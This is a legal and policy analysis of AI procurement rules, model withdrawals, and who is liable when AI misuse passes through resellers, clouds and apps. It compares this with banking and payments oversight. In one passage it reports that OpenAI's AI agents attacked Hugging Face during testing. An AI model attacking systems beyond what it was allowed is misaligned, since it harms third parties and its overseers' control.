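GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in March, within days of the Pentagon's formal designation. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the AI from refusing a request because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies".

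Suppose an agency buys Claude through a reseller and asks Claude to work out a named person's daily movements from data the agency may lawfully use. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits this without the person's consent. If Claude refused because of that policy, the reseller would breach its contract with the government, even though it could not change Claude. The draft made the seller responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even one that wasn't a subcontractor.

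The draft also didn't require sellers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A seller would presumably have had to switch off separate filters and remove instructions that told the model to decline. The draft was much less clear about refusals that came from training, since it forbade them but didn't require the only changes that would reliably remove them.

The draft would also have made monitoring harder. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, with human review allowed only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. A developer would have had trouble using either exception to let its staff read flagged prompts for signs of misuse.

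The advocacy group ARI's letter, *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), expressed "grave concerns" about the lawful-purpose licence, among other things, and industry objected too. In June, GSA (2026) published a revised draft for comment. It dropped both the licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government to the purposes in each contract, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes in the final version and doesn't mention the return of either provision. The final clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which is binding policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

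| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the terms must reach | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with separate terms for each | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Duty to make answers factual and objective | "Commercial efforts" | "Ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government may suspend the AI | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time |
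| If the seller's own policies conflict | The government's clause wins | The government's clause wins | The government's clause wins |

The last row matters most for usage policies. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. Without the lawful-purpose licence, though, a usage policy has less to conflict with in the clause. A ban on tracking people without consent may be compatible with the clause, while a refusal to answer a factual question might not be.

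Whether a developer has to accept the clause now seems to depend on who runs its model, because the clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. If an agency's reseller uses an ordinary Claude model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS handles the data and Anthropic doesn't, so the clause may bind AWS but not Anthropic. If the reseller uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data and probably has to accept the clause. A developer that wants to keep its own rules intact might therefore prefer the arrangement in which it handles the least government data.

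Where Anthropic hasn't accepted the clause, its own contract still applies. Anthropic could suspend the reseller for breaching the Usage Policy, and the reseller would then fail to deliver what it had promised the government. If the government terminates for cause, the final clause caps a seller's liability for the cost of removing its AI at 25% of the order. On a $2 million order, a reseller with a 5% margin would earn $100,000 and could owe up to $500,000. That reseller has little reason to side with the developer in a dispute over what the policy forbids.

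The clause also requires the seller to tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. A reseller can do this only if the developer tells it about the change.

### How fast a model can disappear

Governments can also restrict the supply of AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 until 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare argued that such interventions amount to a licensing system, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

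AWS removed both models from Bedrock on the day of the order. Because AWS ran the machines, it could carry out the order without customers' agreement or knowledge. It can cut off access the same way for breaches of a usage policy. Deciding which customers should lose access usually slows a cloud provider down, but in June every customer lost it, so no such decision was needed.

Removing a model from the buyer's side takes much longer. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to get Claude out of its systems, because staff had to find every place that used it and then install a working replacement. Much of the department's anxiety comes from this gap, since a model can be cut off within a day but take up to 180 days to replace. The Washington majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, and in June a commercial model did become unavailable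 within hours. But the government had ordered that shutdown, and it had nothing to do with Anthropic's usage policy.

A military system might well have kept running, because it may use a separate copy of the model that a withdrawal from the public cloud doesn't affect.

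## Who is legally responsible when misuse passes through an intermediary?

A government can order an AI model off the market, but someone who loses their savings to a scam written with the model has to find someone to sue. The fraudster is often anonymous or abroad, while the companies that distributed the model are easier to find and more likely to have money. Those companies' contracts with one another decide which of them bears a loss, but the victim signed none of those contracts, so general law decides whether the victim has a claim against any of the companies.

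### How contracts divide the losses

The contracts shift responsibility towards the end user. AWS makes Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their end users type and for what the model generates. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platforms that sell Claude. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including any purchases.

Developers also limit what a customer can recover from them. For beta services, Anthropic's limit is $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is less. If a beta feature fails and costs a tutoring company $500,000, the company can recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic, even if it pays Anthropic $200,000 a year.

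A developer can indemnify its customers by promising to bear the cost of certain claims against them. OpenAI offers its API customers an indemnity for claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. A customer loses this protection if it or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant safety feature or filter. A tutoring app could therefore lose its indemnity for an answer because one student found a way around a filter.

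The indemnity also excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products. Wrappers routinely do both, so they could have trouble relying on the indemnity, although a court might apply the exclusion only where the change caused the infringement. The indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't help an app maker whose user had committed fraud.

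These limits don't bind the victim, but the victim can't easily rely on the contracts either. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, people who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram argued that Meta had broken its own terms, which ban such advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge rejected this argument because the terms imposed a duty on Meta's users and Meta had promised no concrete steps of its own. A court would probably also reject a victim's claim based on Anthropic's ban on fraud.

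### Does Section 230 cover text that a model wrote?

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Its key sentence bars treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* gives the example of defamation on Facebook, for which the person who posted it is responsible and Meta isn't. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* notes that the protection covers companies that merely carry information as well as those that host it. It doesn't cover intellectual property claims.

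With a chatbot, it is harder to say who provided the information, because the user typed a request but the model wrote the answer. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't protect AI companies here, according to Brown. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said the protection "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content, but added that no court had settled the question. A 2023 Senate bill would have explicitly excluded generative AI from the protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

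*Bouck* is one of the rulings closest to this question so far. Meta offers advertisers an AI tool that rewrites their text and produces new images. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes how a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week, and the tool added lines such as "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". In March 2026, the judge allowed the case to continue because Meta had allegedly written part of the fraud. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the judge as concluding that the language "is still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers inspired it.

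On the same day, the same judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (Northern District of California, 2026), but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. Financial professionals had complained that Meta spread advertisements falsely showing them endorsing stocks. Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers had written the advertisements and Meta had only distributed them.

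Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think the judge should have protected Meta in *Bouck* too. They argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. That is a reasonable argument about blame, but Section 230 protection depends on who created the content, "in whole or in part", and a tool that works the same way for every user can still generate part of a false statement.

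The judge still dismissed *Bouck* in June. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta made false statements that led them to buy shares. This made their case a securities claim, and a federal law bars bringing such claims under state law. As a result, no court decided whether Meta had helped the scammers.

If other courts follow the March ruling, a company's protection will depend on how directly it is involved in generating the text. An app store or a router has a good argument for protection, since another company's computers produce the text. AWS has a weaker argument for Bedrock, where its own machines generate the text using Anthropic's model. *Bouck* doesn't resolve how to treat a company that runs another company's model, because Meta both supplied and ran its tool.

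Developers have also faced defamation claims over what their models wrote. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a similar case. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Warnings would protect a developer less in a fraud case, because the person who receives a scam email never sees them.

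### Knowing about wrongdoing and helping it

Even without Section 230's protection, a company can win a lawsuit, because the victim still needs a legal ground for holding it liable. The usual ground is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else do wrong.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by hosting and recommending the Islamic State's posts. The court held that a company aids a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part so as to help the wrong succeed, and that these companies had treated the group like any other user.

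In 2025, the US Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided sales to drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which sold to dealers, and some of those dealers supplied the cartels. Mexico hadn't shown that the manufacturers knew which ones.

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026, concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to copy music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for copying but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

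The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or its service has no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. The ruling strongly favors cloud providers, but it interprets copyright law. Victims of fraud usually sue under state aiding-and-abetting law, which may be less favorable to providers.

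Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the other justices had narrowed the law too much. In her view, Cox could have been liable for aiding and abetting if it had known enough about specific infringements, but each notice identified only a connection, not the person using it. Cox also sold service to smaller internet companies, each with thousands of customers of its own, and she compared those sales to the gun makers' sales through distributors.

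A router's account on Bedrock fits that comparison well. AWS may know that somebody behind the account is writing scams without knowing who. End-user identifiers let a provider block one person in an app of 50,000, but they would also weaken this defence if the provider did nothing, because they show which user is responsible.

State courts may also find knowledge more easily. Under California's rule, a company is liable if it knows someone is committing a wrong and gives substantial help. In *Bouck*, the judge thought some advertisements were so obviously fraudulent that a jury could infer Meta knew about them once they had passed through its review system. One showed a Bank of America strategist promoting free stock tips in a WhatsApp group.

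### Google and the Character.AI case

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a cloud provider can share liability for an app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app, and killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The app was available in Apple's and Google's stores, but she didn't sue Apple, and her claims against Google concerned its technology and cloud services.

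In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue, assuming, as she had to at that stage, that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She held that an app can count as a product when the complaint concerns its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not when it concerns the ideas the app expresses. This distinction matters because someone injured by a defective product generally doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless.

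One of the two main theories of liability against Google was that it had made a defective component, because it had allegedly contributed AI technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. Merely publishing similar technology wouldn't have been enough for this theory.

The other theory was aiding and abetting. Ordinary business services don't count as substantial help, but Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs, and the app couldn't have run without them. The two companies were also unusually close. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which declined to release their model in 2021 and rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. The judge thought Google's research into the dangers of such chatbots could support an inference that it knew the app was defective. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character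 AI Can Proceed*, points out that Google could later have responded with evidence of improvements made since 2021.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits. The court therefore never had to decide whether Google was liable, and its earlier ruling shows only what a plaintiff may argue.

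An app maker that signs up for Bedrock with a credit card does not have the kind of relationship with AWS that Character.AI has with Google. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic, as investor and supplier, looks more like that one, but a plaintiff would still have to show that Amazon knew about the particular defect or wrong.

### California's case about foreseeable harm

A state can sue without being a customer or a victim. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in July. The state says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

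California's suit against OpenAI relies on two laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets a court stop a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the suit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

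If the state wins, a developer may have a duty to guard against foreseeable dangers, even towards people who never used its products. But OpenAI ran these agents itself. When a stranger commits fraud through another company's app, the developer has much less control and can argue that the stranger's crime caused the harm. Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI is about harm to ChatGPT's own users and relies partly on product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

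The claim about misleading the public creates an odd incentive to promise less about safety. If a developer publishes detailed safety promises, a state can compare the developer's conduct with them. A reseller that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception, though it can still be accused of carelessness just as easily.

### The European rules

The EU has no single law on who pays when AI causes harm. The European Commission withdrew a proposal for one in 2025. Three other laws cover parts of the question.

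The AI Act puts most duties on the provider of an AI system, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. For high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants, Article 25 can shift those duties to another company in the supply chain. A company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An app maker that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool would take on the provider's duties.

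The chatbot's original supplier must then cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A usage policy could do this by banning such uses outright. Anthropic's policy allows Claude to help with hiring decisions if a qualified person reviews them, so it probably wouldn't count as ruling them out. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

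The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation.

Under the Digital Services Act, companies that store information for their users, including cloud providers, aren't liable for illegal content if they don't know about it and act quickly once they do. They must give people a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. Governments may not require them to monitor everything they store.

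The EU's liability protection for companies that host content covers information that a user provides. A fraudster's prompt clearly qualifies, but it's unsettled whether the model's answer does. Section 230 in the US raises much the same problem, though the EU's protection is weaker because a company loses it by leaving content up after learning about it.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The person can sue the maker of the finished app and the maker of a defective component, which could be a model. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a product was defective. Companies can't use a contract to avoid liability to the victim.

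A case like Garcia's would be easier to bring under this directive, which covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. An app store would face a claim mainly when the victim could find no responsible company in the EU and the store had made the app look like its own. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so most fraud victims can't use it.

### One fraud and four possible defendants

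Suppose a small company sells a $20-a-month app that writes business letters using Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock. A fraudster signs up under a false name and has the app write emails that appear to come from a law firm. The emails ask home buyers to send their deposits to a new bank account. Thirty buyers lose $60,000 each, or $1.8 million in total, and the fraudster disappears.

The app's maker stored the letters but never checked them. AWS had classifier scores but no text, and Anthropic had neither.

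| Defendant | Claim in the US | Main weakness | Claim in the EU | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Fraud | Nobody can find the fraudster | Fraud | Nobody can find the fraudster |
| App maker | Aiding the fraud, or negligence | It didn't know; its duty to strangers is doubtful | Negligence under national law | Some countries rarely compensate purely financial loss |
| AWS | Aiding the fraud, or negligence | It sold an ordinary service and had only scores | Negligence under national law | It may have hosting protection |
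| Anthropic | Negligent design, because Claude wrote the emails | The emails may have looked like normal letters | Negligence under national law | It had no way to see the fraud |

The app's maker is the most exposed because it had the text and the user's account. Its best defence in the US is that it didn't know about the fraud, since carelessly failing to notice a fraud isn't the same as knowingly helping it. The negligence claim is uncertain because American courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In *Bouck*, the court let such a claim proceed, but that was an early ruling and concerned Meta's active role. In Europe, the result would depend on the country. German law usually doesn't compensate financial loss caused by carelessness alone, while French law is more generous.

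Small changes to these facts would greatly affect the company's liability. If it had advertised "letters that look like they came from your bank", a victim could argue that it encouraged fraud. If one buyer had reported the emails after the third theft and the company had left the account open, the other 27 buyers would have a much stronger claim. In the EU, that report could also end any hosting protection the company had.

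Even a victim who won in court might not get paid, because with 2,000 subscribers the app would earn $480,000 a year, far less than the buyers lost. The victims would then have a strong reason to sue AWS and Anthropic, which have the most money of the defendants but the weakest connection to the fraud.

### Can looking for misuse make a company easier to sue?

In the US, checking customers for misuse can increase a company's legal risk. Aiding and abetting normally requires actual knowledge, which is harder for a victim to prove if the company never looked. The *Garcia* ruling cites two 2014 decisions by the same federal appeals court. In one, a bank that had ignored warning signs in a customer's account wasn't liable, because ignoring them didn't show knowledge. In the other, a bank's own fraud investigator had examined a customer's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. The court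 held that this could show the bank knew about a Ponzi scheme.

*Bouck* goes further and suggests that a company can know something through its software. Meta said its ad review was automated and no person had seen the scams. The judge answered that Meta couldn't use its own choice of software to claim ignorance. Tushnet, a law professor, objects that this punishes a company for automated review when it could have done no review at all. Goldman, also a law professor, thinks the judge should have looked more carefully at when a machine's findings count as knowledge.

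An AI provider's legal responsibility should depend heavily on how reliable a flag is. In the earlier example of a classifier searching for rare abuse, about 98% of flags were wrong, so a flag like that shouldn't count as knowledge that a customer is a criminal. It could count as knowledge if a reviewer reads the emails and concludes that they are fraudulent.

Once a company knows about misuse, its legal exposure depends on how quickly it acts. Suppose AWS confirmed on Monday that a fraudster was using the letter-writing app and told the app's maker, which closed the account on Tuesday. Neither company would have knowingly helped with the earlier emails. But if the maker left the account open until the end of the month, every later victim could say that it had knowingly helped the fraudster. Investigating misuse and then failing to act is therefore the riskiest choice.

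Companies that don't look for misuse also face risks. In *Garcia*, the judge held that releasing an app that poses a foreseeable risk can create a duty to take precautions. California's case relies on similar reasoning, and a jury may be unsympathetic to a company that chose not to check. But lawyers can explain the danger of knowing about misuse more easily than the uncertain penalty for not knowing, which may make some companies too cautious about investigating.

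The legal protections for companies that look for misuse are incomplete. Section 230 protects services that restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable, which mainly helps when a blocked customer sues. It doesn't protect a company that found fraud and did nothing, unless someone else provided the content. After *Bouck*, a company whose model wrote the fraudulent emails can't be confident that this exception applies.

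Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, carefully and in good faith. If it finds some, it still has to act quickly. AI providers can rely fully on this rule only if courts decide that their models' output falls under the Act.

Who holds the records also affects who knows about misuse. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, only the customer can read the flagged text, which probably makes Anthropic and the cloud provider harder to sue. But a customer that receives an alert about one of its own users can no longer claim it didn't know.

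## What does banking and payments regulation show?

American banks must report signs of crime they spot in customers' accounts to the government, and federal law protects them from lawsuits over those reports. AI companies that look for misuse have no similar general protection. Like model developers, banks reach many of their customers through intermediaries, and they have had duties to police those customers for decades.

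### How regulators reach companies they don't license

A bank needs a licence, so regulators can inspect it, fine it and ultimately close it. A company that makes a budgeting app often has no such licence. US regulators oversee it mainly by holding its partner bank responsible.

According to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a 1992 law let the Treasury require internal controls against money laundering, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added customer identification. A bank collects and checks a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. It then monitors the account, and it generally has 30 days after detecting a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more to file a suspicious-activity report. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer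 about the report. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS usually begins by emailing the customer to ask for an explanation.

Regulators explained how these duties apply to a bank that works through other companies in the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). The three agencies, which supervise American banks, wrote that "the use of third parties does not abrogate these responsibilities". They advise banks to investigate a supplier before signing, and to consider contract terms that:

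- let the bank audit the supplier and its relevant subcontractors
- make the supplier give notice when it uses a subcontractor
- let the bank leave without penalty if its regulator tells it to
- confirm that regulators may examine the supplier's work for the bank, which the law already allows

Anthropic's right to ask its Bedrock customers questions is much weaker.

The guidance isn't binding. But examiners review how each bank manages its suppliers and can lower the bank's rating, so banks have good reason to treat the guidance as rules and pass it on to their suppliers. Federal Financial Analytics' *Third-Party Risk Management, Compliance Standards* (2023) described the effect as "dramatically expanding the de facto regulatory perimeter".

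Banks can only oversee suppliers effectively if those suppliers need their business. Many small banks rent the software that runs their accounts from a few large "core providers". Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators think these firms sometimes tell banks too little and disrupt banks' checks on them, and have proposed supervising the firms more closely. The developer of a small homework app would have the same trouble auditing Amazon.

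Regulators are now loosening much of this system. In August, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In September, the agencies proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a less prescriptive version, though banks would still be responsible for what their suppliers do (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*). The public can comment until 16 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*). FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau in charge of anti-money-laundering rules, has also proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systematic failures" instead of technical ones.

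### Counting returned payments

A gym that takes $40 a month from a member's bank account usually does it through the ACH network, which moves payments between American accounts. The gym may hire a processor, which sends the debits through the processor's own bank. If the member never agreed to the payment, the member's bank returns it with a code giving the reason.

Nacha, the body that writes the network's rules, makes the bank that sent the debits responsible for the merchants and processors behind them. Nacha's *Risk and Quality Rules Fact Sheet* (2019) gives three limits on returned debits:

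| Reason for the return | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder didn't authorise the debit | 0.5% | The bank may have to report to Nacha and pay fines |
| Administrative problems, such as a wrong account number | 3% | Nacha may start an inquiry |
| Any reason | 15% | Nacha may start an inquiry |

Nacha (2025) gives the example of a merchant that sent 100,000 debits over April and May. Customers' banks returned 500 of them as unauthorised, a rate of 0.5%. Calculating this rate doesn't require knowing what the merchant sells or reading anything its customers wrote.

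The return rate limit was more than 16 times the network's 2013 average of 0.03%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *New ACH Return Rate Threshold on the Horizon* (2014). An honest merchant can therefore have a rate several times the average, perhaps because its customers forget what they signed up for, and still stay under the limit.

The rate has to be calculated for each merchant. Suppose a processor has 100 merchants that each send 10,000 debits. Banks return 1,000 debits from one merchant as unauthorised and three from each of the others. The processor's overall rate is 0.13%, well below the 0.5% limit, but the bad merchant's rate is 10%. Nacha's *DFI Checklists for Implementation* (2019) therefore tells banks to review rates by company ID, a label that every batch of debits carries. Apps can attach similar identifiers for end users to AI requests, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic generally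 requires them.

Nacha's rules also require the bank that sent an unauthorised debit to pay a fee to the bank that had to return it. The fact sheet put a reasonable fee at $3.50 to $5.50, so the bad merchant above would cost its bank $3,500 to $5,500. That gives the bank a reason to drop the merchant even if Nacha never notices.

The rate of ACH payments returned as unauthorised fell from 0.06% in 2005 to 0.03% in 2012. The Atlanta Fed's *Is It the Right Time for Lower ACH Return Rate Thresholds* (2013) credits monitoring of return rates with helping. That is plausible, but the original 1% limit was only introduced in 2008, and banks and Nacha were also taking other steps against fraud in the same years.

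The limits have gaps. They work only after customers have lost money and noticed. They also miss a scammer who persuades a victim to send the money, because the victim authorised that payment. And a merchant can lower its rate by adding harmless debits. The merchant with 1,000 bad debits out of 10,000 would need to add 190,000 harmless ones to reach 0.5%, which is expensive but possible for somebody who controls other accounts.

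Before a bank signs up a merchant to take cards, it has to check MATCH, a shared Mastercard database of merchants that other banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. A listing lasts five years. AI providers lack something like this for catching a scammer who is banned by AWS and then opens an account with Google. A merchant listed by mistake usually has to persuade the bank that listed it to remove the entry, and may be unable to take cards in the meantime.

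Nacha's penalties are also easier to study than those of AI providers. PaymentsFirst (2026) publishes real cases from Nacha's system of fines, with the names changed. AWS, Google and Microsoft could do the same without embarrassing any customer.

### The failure of Synapse

Synapse was a technology company that connected consumer apps to banks. The apps offered accounts, the banks held the money, and Synapse kept track of which customer owned what. It filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and hoped to sell its assets for $9.7 million, according to the first court report by the trustee, former FDIC head Jelena McWilliams (McWilliams, 2024). The buyer pulled out within three weeks. Synapse dismissed its last employees on 24 May, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their accounts (Banking Dive).

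McWilliams first estimated that customers had balances of $265 million but the banks held only $180 million (NBC Los Angeles' *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing*). Later estimates of the gap ranged from $65 million to $96 million. In a letter to regulators, McWilliams wrote that many customers couldn't pay for "basic living expenses and food" (PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*).

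The known shortfall was in pooled accounts. Four banks held about $219 million in accounts "for the benefit of" Synapse's customers. Each bank could see the total but relied on Synapse's records to know each person's share. Some customers had ordinary deposit accounts instead, and the trustee's July report (Cravath, 2024) mentions no known shortfall in those. The pooled accounts may have differed in other ways too, but a real bankruptcy is unlikely to offer a much clearer comparison.

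The banks eventually paid out most of the $219 million. The shortfall remained, and by the time McWilliams asked the court to end the case, there was no money left to determine its cause or exact size (PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*). Deposit insurance didn't help, because it pays when a bank fails, and none of these banks had failed.

Regulators could act most easily against the banks. In June 2024, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve, one of the four, to improve how it managed its partnerships with financial apps. It based the order on examinations from 2023, so the examiners had found the weakness before the collapse but hadn't got the bank to fix it in time.

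A router is in a similar position to Synapse, because it may have the only record of which app sent each request. If it goes out of business or loses that record, nobody can reconstruct it. An AI provider could guard against this by requiring routers to attach identifiers to every request or to keep their customer records in a form the provider can use.

### Card companies and lawful content

Return rates measure harm to payers. Card companies also restrict what merchants sell, and those rules are much vaguer. One Mastercard rule restricts material that is illegal or might damage Mastercard's brand.

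In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving Steam and itch.io, two online game stores, because the stores sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam's owner, Valve, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including ones nobody had complained about, and began restoring the free ones about a week later.

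Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had talked to the processors and their banks, and that the processors had then rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games, citing Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Both accounts could be true. A vague rule can get stricter as it passes from one company to the next, because a processor might lose its access to the network if it is too lenient but loses only a few merchants if it is too strict. Game developers had nobody to appeal to, because no company accepted that it had made the decision.

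Civitai, a site for image-generation models, had similar trouble that spring. It tightened its rules on sexual content in April to satisfy payment companies, but its card processor dropped it in May because it still allowed explicit AI-generated images. Around the same time, Civitai banned models of real people, which addressed a serious abuse. But the payment companies' pressure over explicit images in general also affected people making lawful pictures of invented characters.

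AI developers and clouds could cause the same problem. If Amazon asked a router to prevent "harmful" use without defining it, and threatened to cut off its whole account, the router would probably drop any app it considered risky.

### Operation Choke Point and "debanking"

In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Its first case, against Four Oaks Bank, a small bank in North Carolina, was strong. The bank paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud, including merchants that had more than 30% of their payments returned.

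The operation is now remembered mostly for the criticism in Congress that banks were dropping lawful customers to avoid trouble. In 2011, the FDIC had published examples of merchants it associated with high risk, listing legal businesses such as payday lenders and firearms sellers alongside outright scams. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

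President Trump issued an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking" on 7 August 2025. Cooley's *Executive Order Guarantees Efforts Against Debanking Will Continue* (2025) explains that the term means restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disagrees with the customer's lawful business. The order directed regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Guarantees Fair Banking for All Americans*, 2025).

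The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (April 2026) announced a final rule that bars the OCC and FDIC from penalising a bank over its reputation or pushing it to close accounts because of customers' views. One of the agencies' reasons was that nobody had clearly explained how a bank should measure reputation risk. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to a 0.5% return rate, which a bank can measure.

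The OCC also investigated the nine largest national banks. Its report of 14 October drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The report found that all nine had policies restricting certain industries, including coal, oil and gas, firearms, tobacco, detention facilities and digital assets. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said one bank had refused to help a firearms business sell shares because the business's policies on lawful gun sales didn't match the bank's standards.

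The evidence about industries is stronger than the evidence about personal beliefs. The OCC formally found that the policies "may have led" to customers losing access because of their politics or religion, which is weaker than Gould's claim of "irrefutable evidence". Law professor Adam Levitin had called the December 2025 preliminary findings a "nothing burger" that showed extra review but no refusals (Banking Dive). Gould's firearms example partly answers that objection. The OCC was carrying out a presidential order, and Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) quotes experts who suspect political motives.

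Banks dropped whole groups of customers long before this dispute. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for types of customers they considered high-risk for money laundering. Costs explain much of this. If a small money-transfer shop earns a bank $500 a year and takes $800 of staff time to monitor, the bank loses money on the account even if the owner is honest.

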